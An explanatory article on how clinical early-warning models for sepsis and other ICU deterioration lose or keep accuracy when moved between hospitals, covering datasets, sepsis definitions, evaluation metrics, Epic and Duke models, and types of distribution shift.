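# Moving clinical early-warning models between hospitals with different patients and charting habits

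## What early-warning models are and what they read

A clinical early-warning model is a computer program that repeatedly estimates during a hospital stay how likely a patient is to get dangerously worse in the next few hours. It uses data from the electronic health record, the database where a hospital keeps its patients' measurements, test results, orders and treatments. Researchers mostly build these models to predict sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection), acute kidney injury and death. Much of the work concerns intensive care units (ICUs), where staff watch patients closely and record many measurements. The warnings are meant to give staff more time to act. In sepsis, each hour of delay in treatment raises mortality, according to *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026).

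Developers usually train a model on past records from one hospital, the source hospital. The model often performs worse when it is used at another, the target hospital. Part of the reason is that the patients differ. This is called covariate shift when the mix of patients changes but a patient with given characteristics runs the same risk at both hospitals. Another part is that staff measure and chart at different rates. The model's only input is the chart, so a change in charting habits can make its predictions less accurate even if the two hospitals' patients are identical.

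### From the bedside to an alert

A bedside monitor follows an ICU patient's heart rate and blood pressure continuously, but an early-warning model gets only the values that reach the chart, and only once they reach it. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a public database from a Boston hospital in which every bedside entry carries two timestamps, one for the time to which the measurement applies and one for when staff validated it. A researcher who replays old records by the first timestamp gives the model values that a live system would not have had yet.

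Laboratory values reach the record in more steps. A clinician orders the test, a nurse draws blood, and the laboratory returns a number. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), the documentation of the database's current release, lists one identifier for the clinician who ordered each laboratory test and another for the person who charted each bedside entry. Nearly every value is in the record because somebody decided to obtain it. That person may have been worried about the patient, following a protocol, or doing the morning round of blood tests. The 2023 paper plots the stay of one patient admitted after a cardiac arrest, whose temperature was taken far more often at the start because staff were deliberately controlling it.

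Software then turns the chart into a table with one row per hour. *Generalisability of deep learning-based early warning in the intensive care unit* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) used 52 inputs, and Do and colleagues later used the same set. Four are fixed (age, sex, height and weight), and 48 change over time: seven vital signs, 39 laboratory values, urine output and the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. When an hour contains several readings of the same input, Do and colleagues keep the median, so six or sixty heart rates become one number.

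Treatments are mostly absent from this list, apart from the oxygen fraction. Rockenschaub and colleagues left out drugs and procedures, along with the patient's other illnesses. MIMIC-IV holds prescriptions, drug administrations and infusions, so a developer could include them. Without them, the input data don't show whether a drug is holding up a patient's blood pressure.

Most laboratory columns are empty in most rows because staff don't measure values such as lactate every hour, but most neural networks need a number in every cell. If a patient's lactate is 1.8 at 08:00 and the next test comes at 16:00, the rows from 09:00 to 15:00 repeat 1.8. If nobody has tested her lactate yet, the software fills in the average from the training patients. A 0/1 flag beside each input marks filled-in values so that the model can separate them from real ones. The flag also shows when staff chose to test,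 which partly reflects their own habits.

The model, typically a neural network built for sequences, takes all the rows so far and returns an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the event will begin within, say, six hours. Each hour it gets another row and returns a new estimate. An alert goes out when the estimate crosses a chosen threshold. Do and colleagues simulated this on the Boston records with a threshold that caught 80% of the hours leading up to sepsis. Each patient who never developed sepsis set off an average of 0.25 alarms an hour, or six a day. Silencing repeat alarms for four hours cut the rate to 0.06 an hour, or about one every 17 hours.

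### The public datasets

Hospitals seldom share records, so much of the evidence on moving models comes from a handful of public ICU databases.

Two of these databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III, published in 2015, covers more than 40,000 patients. MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, and its current release holds 94,458 ICU stays up to 2022, though many studies used older releases that stop in 2019. The databases overlap from 2008 to 2012, and Johnson and colleagues gave every patient a new identifier, so nobody can match the patients who appear in both. Researchers who train a model on one and test it on the other are therefore testing partly on the same patients.

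The eICU database has 200,859 stays from 208 hospitals across the United States, including stays in step-down units, which sit between intensive care and an ordinary ward. HiRID, from Bern University Hospital in Switzerland, has almost 34,000 admissions from 2008 to 2016 and is unusually fine-grained, with an entry every two minutes. AmsterdamUMCdb has 23,106 admissions from one academic centre in the Netherlands. Rockenschaub and colleagues put four of the five (all but MIMIC-III) into a common format, covering stays between 2003 and 2019, and counted the outcomes:

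| Dataset | Stays included | Died in the ICU | Acute kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 20,636 | 15.8% | 18.6% | 4.2% |
| HiRID | 32,338 | 8.2% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| eICU | 182,774 | 5.5% | 37.9% | 4.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | 75,652 | 7.3% | 41.7% | 5.6% |

(Each percentage refers to the stays eligible for that prediction task; for death, that means patients who were still in the ICU after 30 hours.)

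These large differences may not all come from the patients themselves. Amsterdam's patients were mostly surgical and eICU's mostly medical, but Rockenschaub and colleagues also dropped 80 of the eICU hospitals from the sepsis task because their records contained no sepsis cases, which the researchers took as a sign of poor recording.

### What the models predict, and how researchers date it

To train a model, researchers need to know which patients had the event and when it began, but for sepsis no single field in the record gives this information. In *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016) define sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection, and they acknowledge that no gold-standard test for it exists. For practical use, they identify it by suspected infection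 plus a rise of at least two points in the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score. SOFA gives zero to four points to each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. Patients with suspected infection and a score of two or more have a hospital mortality of about 10%. Mortality is above 40% in septic shock, the severe subset in which patients need drugs to keep mean arterial pressure at 65 mm Hg or above and have a lactate over 2 mmol/L despite enough fluid.

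Rockenschaub and colleagues turned the sepsis rule into code. Infection is suspected when staff take a culture and give antibiotics close enough together, and continue the antibiotics for at least three days. The time of suspicion is when they took the culture or started the antibiotics, whichever came first. Sepsis begins at the first two-point SOFA rise between 48 hours before that time and 24 hours after it.

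The team treating the woman with the bowel surgery sends a blood culture at 10:00 and starts antibiotics at noon. At 18:00 a blood test shows that her creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, has risen from 1.0 to 2.1 mg/dL. That is worth two SOFA points, so her sepsis is counted as starting at 18:00, and the model's training labels mark the six hours before as hours when it should have raised the alarm. Had the team run the same test at noon and got the same result, her sepsis would have been counted as starting at noon, even if her kidneys had followed the same course.

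The rule also changes with the database. HiRID has no record of cultures and eICU's culture records are unreliable, so Rockenschaub and colleagues used antibiotics alone in both. Small choices like this can greatly change the measured rate of sepsis. Moor and colleagues had earlier found sepsis in as many as 37% of HiRID stays, against 6.6% in the table above, and Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that their own three-day requirement explains the gap. The sepsis labels discussed here use the original SOFA score, but *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* describes a revised version from 2025.

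Acute kidney injury has a more mechanical definition, from the international KDIGO guideline. The mildest stage requires creatinine to rise by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to reach 1.5 times its baseline, or urine output to stay below 0.5 ml per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours. Applying this definition still depends on what the chart contains. When no weight is on record, Rockenschaub and colleagues assume 75 kg. A 100 kg man who passes 45 ml an hour for six hours meets the urine criterion at his real weight (0.45 ml/kg per hour) but not at the assumed one (0.6 ml/kg per hour).

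HiRID records that a patient died but not when, so the researchers used the time of the last recorded heart rate or blood pressure as the time of death.

### Measuring how good a model is

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 50 develop sepsis, and a model that flags 200 patients, including 40 of the 50.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that the outcome follows: 40 of 200, or 20%.
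- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. At 0.80, the model gets the order right in 80 of 100 such pairs; 0.5 is a coin flip.
- The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages positive predictive value over all levels of sensitivity. Random guessing scores the outcome's own frequency, here 0.05. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, therefore divide by that frequency, so that an AUPRC of 0.10 in this example becomes 2.0, twice as good as guessing.
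- Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and actual rates. If the model gives 300 patients a 10% risk, about 30 of them should get sepsis; if 15 do, it overstates the risk twofold.
- Log loss charges the model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A patient who does get sepsis costs 0.11 if the model said 90% and 2.30 if it said 10%. Training usually consists of pushing this number down.

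When a model moves to another hospital, one of these measures can change while another stays the same. Suppose the model above moves to a hospital where 10% of patients get sepsis instead of 5%, and it still catches 80% of them and flags about 17% of everyone else. Its positive predictive value rises from 20% to about 35%, although it is no better at distinguishing patients who get sepsis from those who don't. For this reason, Do and colleagues prefer AUROC for comparisons between hospitals. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration. Halving every predicted risk leaves the AUROC unchanged because the patients stay in the same order, even if the calibration becomes much worse.

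A model that scores patients every hour produces dozens of scores for each one, and its measured performance depends on which scores are counted. Do and colleagues trained a model on MIMIC-IV and tested it on 40,132 ICU stays from the Charité hospital in Berlin. Counting every hourly score gave an AUROC of 0.67, while counting one score per patient, six hours before onset, gave 0.61. Taking each patient's highest score gave a similar result to the hourly method until the researchers matched the observation times of patients with and without sepsis, which raised the AUROC by 0.08. Before matching, the patients without sepsis had longer records and so more chances of a high score by luck. The researchers recommend the hourly method because it is closest to how staff would use such a model. If one paper reports 0.75 and another 0.67, the difference may come from how the scores were counted rather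 than from the models.

### Why the comparison needs a locally trained model

Comparing a transferred model's performance at the target hospital with its performance at its original hospital can make the transfer look more or less successful than it was, because patients at some hospitals are easier to rank by risk than patients at others.

Rockenschaub and colleagues give an example of a model that scored higher on a new dataset than on its own, but still did worse than a model trained on the new data. Their sepsis model trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, while a model trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 there. The eICU score did not reveal this gap of 0.055. Where the target hospital has enough patients, they recommend also training a model on its own data and reporting the two results together.

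The opposite error appears in Tranchellini and colleagues' results. One of their neural networks, trained on HiRID, scored 0.748 on that dataset and 0.610 on eICU, an apparent loss of 0.138. The same kind of network trained on eICU scored only 0.702 there. So about a third of the drop comes from eICU being a harder dataset, and a better transfer method might recover only about 0.09.

A locally trained model is a fair benchmark only if the hospital has enough data to train it. With 5% of HiRID's training stays, roughly 1,200, the local network scored 0.567, while models imported from Boston and from eICU scored 0.676 and 0.689 with no local data.

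## How early-warning models have performed at new hospitals

Epic Systems, a US electronic health record software company, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals have since used it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to give a score, and it uses the same weights at every hospital. Each patient gets a new score every 15 minutes.

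In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital. They measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis, and only 12% of those it flagged involved sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis, it flagged 183 (7%) whom staff had not given antibiotics in time. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

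In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 to differences in how sepsis was defined, rather than to the model's move to Michigan. Epic had developed the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal ones and excluded scores from after clinicians had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it used a different definition of onset.

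The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test at the same hospital, using scores the model had already given to 77,000 adults. The AUROC was 0.87 when researchers counted scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to chance, when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect the clinicians' own suspicions. Version 1 uses antibiotics as a predictor, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, give this as one possible reason for its poor results elsewhere. The score can rise because a doctor has already started treating a suspected infection, even when there is no new sign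 of sepsis.

Some of the variation between hospitals seems to come from the patients. Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Researchers at Northwell Health pooled 22 external tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026). The sepsis model averaged an AUROC of 0.65, below the range Epic had reported, and none of the tools averaged more than 0.79. An Epic spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the studies covered first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting it to each site.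 That is a reasonable objection, since the search for studies ended in August 2025, before the largest tests of version 2 appeared. But by Epic's own count that month, more than 100 organisations were still running version 1, while 95 were running version 2.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can fine-tune the model by updating its parameters on their own past records.

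Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays) at four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had fine-tuned the model before switching it on. The researchers used scores the live system produced between August 2023 and March 2025, so each score was based only on data already in the chart when it was calculated. They identified sepsis using the Sepsis-3 criteria and excluded scores produced after its onset.

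| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC, one result per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, every score, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
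| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of a first-hour blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, so this time the outside results were no worse than the developer's. Version 1, which kept running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. Version 2 also kept most of its accuracy (0.80 to 0.90) when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta and colleagues, testing version 2 in Massachusetts, found no drop when they stopped counting scores at the first order for cultures or antibiotics. But stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, so version 2 may still benefit from signs that staff are already worried.

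False alarms are still common. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

The alerts were live during the test, so they could prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the model could help create the cases it predicts. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, since sepsis rates did not change after the switch and version 1 had already been sending alerts. A larger problem is that nobody ran version 2 without fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much the tuning helped.

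The model did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. The Michigan and Oregon patients all came from large referral centres, and more of their sepsis cases began later in the stay, which Wong and colleagues think makes sepsis harder to predict.

### Copying another hospital's threshold

A threshold of 14 caught 60% of sepsis cases at Michigan, while Emory needed a threshold of 37 to catch the same share. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss every septic patient whose score peaked between 14 and 36, so it would catch fewer than 60% of cases. If Emory used Michigan's, it would catch more cases, but staff would also get an alert for every patient without sepsis whose score peaked in that range. Epic recommends starting at 25, which is above Michigan's threshold and below the other three.

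The scores are not percentage risks, although they look like them. Dutta and colleagues trained a copy of version 2 on their own system's records and tested it at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, where a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. The threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms was 9 for all patients together and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department, so even a single health system may want more than one threshold. Part of the spread between the four systems may come from the fine-tuning, since a score of 30 in Oregon came from a differently fitted model than a score of 30 at Emory.

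### Missing blood counts and patient subgroups

Sensitivity at all four systems was lower than the 60% in the table. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit until a complete blood count is back, because these early scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. In practice the model missed these patients, and counting them lowers sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood and run the test, so the same model could miss more cases at a slower hospital even if the patients were identical.

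Wong and colleagues also compared the model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, and they found no major departure suggesting that any of these characteristics mattered independently.

The model performed differently in older and younger patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. At a threshold of 25, it flagged 32% of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, but under 1% of those below 34. It missed about a third of the septic patients in the older group and about two thirds in the younger one, though the younger group had only 54 sepsis cases. Results were similar for men and women, and broadly similar across racial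 groups.

### How the sepsis definition and the scoring method change the result

Dutta and colleagues labelled the same 198,494 encounters using three definitions of sepsis. The scores, patients and charts stayed the same, so any difference in AUROC comes from the labels.

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's measure of hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
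| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model was trained on Sepsis-3, yet it ranked patients best by SEP-1. If a developer reports results by SEP-1 and a hospital checks them by the surveillance definition, the model's performance can appear to fall by 0.09 even if the model has not moved to a new hospital.

The part of the hospital affects performance about as much. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients are easier to rank by risk because they range from nearly well to dying, while most ICU patients are already at high risk.

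Tuttle and colleagues tested how the evaluation method affected a sepsis model's measured performance. They first gave each hospitalisation one score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. They then went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight. The AUROC averaged 0.62 across the hours. The first method gave six false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24.

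One argument against scoring whole stays is that it makes the model look better than it is, because it ignores false alerts that septic patients trigger more than eight hours before onset. In one study, patients without sepsis also had short stays, with a median of 4.7 hours against 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had little time to trigger a false alert. The bias ran the other way in the Berlin data of Do and colleagues, where patients without sepsis had the longer records. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on which patients stay longer.

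When Tuttle and colleagues also muted each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often have early false alarms, which muted the alerts that would have come at the right time.

In per-score results for version 2, Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with a model trained on local data, while the untuned model got 0.62 at Tuttle's hospitals. Local training may explain some of the difference, but so may the method of analysis. Almost three quarters of the sepsis cases in Tuttle's data began within 12 hours of arrival, so a model does somewhat better in a pooled analysis if it gives higher scores early in a visit. An hour-by-hour comparison probably removes most of that advantage. Neither team tested a tuned and an untuned copy on the same patients.

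### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's data in sequence. Duke trained it on records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it in routine care since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on 205,005 past encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The AUROC at the four sites ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

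*Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, a preprint by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, reports an AUROC of 0.92 across the whole system. It is unclear which Duke figure to compare this with, because the preprint gives 0.882 for patients held out from the original data, 0.943 for later patients, and, in its discussion, 0.83 for the original model. The model had its highest AUROC at a standalone emergency department, but that was also the hardest place to use it. With the threshold set so that 20% of alerts were correct, the model caught 27% of sepsis cases there, compared with 76% at the main hospital in Akron.

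Valan and colleagues report no local fine-tuning and point to the training data to explain why the model held up so well. About 30% of the patients at Duke were Black, and the share at the Ohio sites ranged from 3% to 30%, so the training data already covered a similarly mixed population. This is plausible, but the study did not compare the model with one trained on a less diverse group.

The design of the test probably explains some of the result. It covered only patients who came through an emergency department, and only their first 36 hours, which is where Dutta and colleagues found sepsis easiest to predict. Valan and colleagues also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, so the AUROC does not measure performance on them.

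They used Duke's earlier sepsis definition, so the labels did not change with the move as they did for Epic's version 1. The definition requires a blood culture order, a sign of organ damage and at least two warning signs from temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white cell count. The model's inputs also include vital signs and laboratory results, so it was partly predicting when its own inputs would cross fixed limits. SEP-1, the definition that gave Dutta and colleagues their highest AUROC, uses the same warning signs.

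### Two intensive care models in Europe

Research models have lost more performance when moved between the United States and Europe. LiSep LSTM, a neural network that predicts septic shock, was published in 2019 and used the Boston data in MIMIC-III. Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) trained one version of the same design on Boston data and another on Amsterdam data, then tested each version on data from both cities, in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*.

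| Tested on | Trained on the same hospital | Trained on the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Amsterdam | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The Boston version's AUROC was only about 0.06 lower in Amsterdam than in Boston, but a model trained in Amsterdam scored 0.12 higher than the Boston version there. The Boston version's confidence interval in Amsterdam is wide (0.68 to 0.85) because Amsterdam had few cases of septic shock.

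The Boston version's probabilities were much further off in Amsterdam than its ranking. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, was 0.146, compared with 0.006 for the local version (lower is better). The share of positive hours was 16 times as large in Boston's test data as in Amsterdam's, so a model trained in Boston probably predicted far more shock than Amsterdam had. The thresholds that best separated patients with and without shock in Amsterdam were 0.43 for the Boston version and 0.01 for the local one, so copying a threshold would have worked poorly here too.

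The charts also differed, with blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, missing from 86.5% of the Amsterdam data and 0.5% of the Boston data. Tan and colleagues suggest this reflects differences in laboratory practice and data availability. They had also dropped records whose units they could not convert, which may have added to the gap. However, they rescaled each hospital's values by that hospital's own averages, which made the transfer easier by removing some of the differences between the hospitals. Their labels follow an older definition of septic shock, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from Sepsis-3 studies.

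Do and colleagues moved a sepsis neural network from Boston to Berlin without retraining it, and its AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Rockenschaub and colleagues had found smaller falls, of 0.07 to 0.10, when they moved such models from MIMIC-IV to the other three public databases. To catch 80% of the hours before sepsis in Berlin, Do's model set off 0.55 alarms an hour in patients who never developed sepsis, more than twice the Boston rate. At some prediction horizons, a plain logistic regression did as well as the neural network or better.

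Part of the fall comes from how the researchers scored the model at the two hospitals. Patients without sepsis tend to be stable in the hours before discharge, which makes them easy to tell apart from septic patients. When Do and colleagues ended each non-septic patient's record at the point where a matched septic patient became ill, the Boston AUROC dropped by 0.06 and the Berlin one barely changed, which narrowed the gap from 0.17 to 0.11.

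The remaining 0.11 may not all come from differences in patients and charting. Berlin's data had no culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from antibiotics alone. By this rule, 10.3% of Berlin stays had sepsis, compared with 5.6% in Boston. The researchers also did not train a network on Berlin's own patients for comparison.

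## How a different patient population changes a model's accuracy

An early-warning model estimates p(y|x), the probability that outcome y follows given x, everything the chart holds about a patient at a given hour (age, heart rate, creatinine and so on). The distribution p(x) describes how often each kind of patient turns up at the hospital. Either p(y|x) or p(x) can differ between two hospitals, and the two kinds of difference affect the model in quite different ways.

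### Covariate shift, label shift and changed risk

Covariate shift means that p(x) differs between the source and target hospitals while p(y|x) is the same. Some statisticians call this case-mix shift, as in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*.

Under label shift, the frequency of the outcome, p(y), differs between hospitals, but the distribution of patient features for a given outcome, p(x|y), is the same. Suppose an outbreak triples the sepsis rate at one hospital. Its septic patients have the same pattern of temperatures and lactate levels as septic patients elsewhere, but sepsis is more common there, so a patient with a fever is more likely to be septic.

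The risk p(y|x) can also differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to how common the outcome is. If one hospital starts antibiotics sooner, its patients may deteriorate less often than patients with the same vital signs elsewhere. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, call this difference in risk concept shift.

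| | Same at both hospitals | Effect on a model that was exactly right at the source |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(y\|x) | Predicted risks stay right; AUROC can move |
| Label shift | p(x\|y) | AUROC stays put; predicted risks are too high or too low |
| Concept shift | Neither, in general | Both can get worse |

A higher sepsis rate at the target hospital could reflect either covariate shift or label shift, because older patients get more sepsis and an older population would raise the rate through covariate shift alone. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) argue in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that the underlying difference between sites is how common a disease's causes are, and that the disease rate follows from this. This suggests a rule of thumb that covariate shift is the natural assumption when a model's inputs are causes of the disease, such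 as age, while label shift fits better when they are consequences, such as fever or lactate. Early-warning models use both kinds of input, so neither assumption can be exactly right.

Outcome rates can differ between hospitals by severity as well as overall. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model for acute kidney injury* describes a model built at one US health system and tested at five others. All five had less kidney injury overall than the source, but three had more moderate and severe injury, so no single correction for the outcome rate could account for the differences.

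### Why a correct model survives and a simplified one does not

Suppose that at two hospitals, sepsis develops in 10% of feverish patients under 70 and 30% of those aged 70 or over. At the source hospital, 80% of feverish patients are under 70, while at the target hospital only half are. A model that uses both fever and age predicts a 10% risk for the younger group and 30% for the older, which is correct at both hospitals regardless of their age mix.

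A model that uses only fever assigns all these patients the same risk. If trained at the source hospital, it assigns 14% (0.8 × 10% plus 0.2 × 30%). The average risk at the target hospital is 20%, so the model understates it by almost a third, even though each type of patient has the same risk at both hospitals.

A plain logistic regression can only make risk rise or fall steadily with each input, but septic patients can have either very high or very low white cell counts. If the source hospital's septic patients mostly have high counts, the model's risk will rise with the count. At a cancer centre, where chemotherapy leaves many patients with very low counts, the model would then give its lowest scores to some of the patients most in danger. More flexible models can fit a risk that rises at both extremes, but only if the source hospital had enough patients at each.

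The fever example also shows that whether a difference between hospitals counts as covariate shift depends on the model's inputs. The two hospitals differ only in p(x) when the model includes age, but they differ in p(y|x) when it doesn't. Rockenschaub and colleagues left drugs, procedures and other illnesses out of their 52 inputs, so hospitals that differ in any of these could differ in p(y|x) even if the biology is identical.

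### How AUROC can fall when every predicted risk is right

A model's AUROC can fall at a new hospital even if its risk estimates remain correct. Suppose a model puts patients into two groups, with sepsis risks of 2% and 20%, and both figures are exactly right at every hospital. Its AUROC is 0.73 at a hospital with equal numbers in each group, but 0.55 at a referral centre where 90% of patients are in the high-risk group. It is lower at the referral centre because most septic patients and most other patients there have the same score, so most of the pairs that AUROC compares are ties. A model trained locally on the same inputs would do no better.

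A different patient mix can also make a model look better than it did at its original hospital. Lasko and colleagues point out that a condition often has several subtypes, some easier to predict than others, and the new hospital may have more patients with the easier ones.

*Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* reports that when models were moved between pairs of hospitals, performance fell in 87% of the evaluations for mortality. It attributes the fall mainly to covariate shift. That may be right, but concept shift or patients whose outcomes are harder to predict would produce the same fall.

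The clearest evidence on case mix in a deployed model comes from the Epic sepsis model, which did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), a letter by researchers from the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University and Washington University, compared nine hospitals using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. The model also did worse where more patients had several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan. The researchers think this is because sepsis is hard to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions. They suggest that such models may be most useful at lower-acuity hospitals.

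However, the comparison covers only nine hospitals, and the three factors probably go together, since a hospital with many cancer patients will also have many patients with several illnesses. The comparison therefore can't show which factor matters. Most of the period also fell during the pandemic, when COVID-19 filled wards with infected patients who were getting worse, which may have made sepsis unusually hard to identify.

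### Outcome rates and the share of correct alerts

A sepsis model's alerts are less often correct where sepsis is rarer, which is a drawback of the advice to use these models at lower-acuity hospitals. Suppose a model flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of those without it. In Oregon, 7.1% of the encounters that Wong and colleagues studied involved sepsis. Out of 1,000 such encounters, the model would flag 43 of the 71 with sepsis and 93 of the 929 without it, so 31% of its alerts would be correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the rate was 2.2%, it would flag 13 of 22 with sepsis and 98 of 978 without it, so 12% of its alerts would be correct.

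Wong and colleagues measured positive predictive values for Epic's version 2 that were closer together, at 26% in Oregon and 20% at MetroHealth, using a threshold that caught 60% of cases. These results imply that the model flagged about 13% of the patients without sepsis in Oregon and only about 5% at MetroHealth. Sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth, which lowered the positive predictive value there, but an easier mix of patients or better local tuning partly offset the drop.

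Label shift also changes what the predicted risks should be, by a known amount. A patient's correct odds at the new hospital are the model's predicted odds, p/(1 − p), times the ratio of the new hospital's overall odds of the outcome to the original hospital's. Suppose a model trained at a 7.1% sepsis rate gives a patient a 20% risk, or odds of 0.25. At a hospital with a 2.2% rate, the multiplier is 0.0225/0.0764, or 0.29, so the patient's risk is about 7%. Every patient's odds shrink by the same factor, so the AUROC doesn't change. The usual repair is recalibration. Lasko and colleagues describe differences in the outcome rate as easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models.

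### Christiana Care and Mayo Clinic

Khoshnevisan and Chi (2020), in *An Adversarial Domain Separation Framework for Septic Shock Early Prediction*, compared the records of two US health systems before building a model to work across both. The records cover adult visits from July 2013 to December 2015, with 210,289 at Christiana Care in Delaware and 121,019 at Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. African American patients made up 22.5% of Christiana's population and about 2% of Mayo's.

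Most clinical measurements also had different distributions at the two systems. For bilirubin, a pigment that builds up when the liver fails, Khoshnevisan and Chi report a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 1.39. This number measures how far one distribution, P, is from another, Q. For each possible value v, take the logarithm of P(v)/Q(v), then average over the values that P produces:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)]

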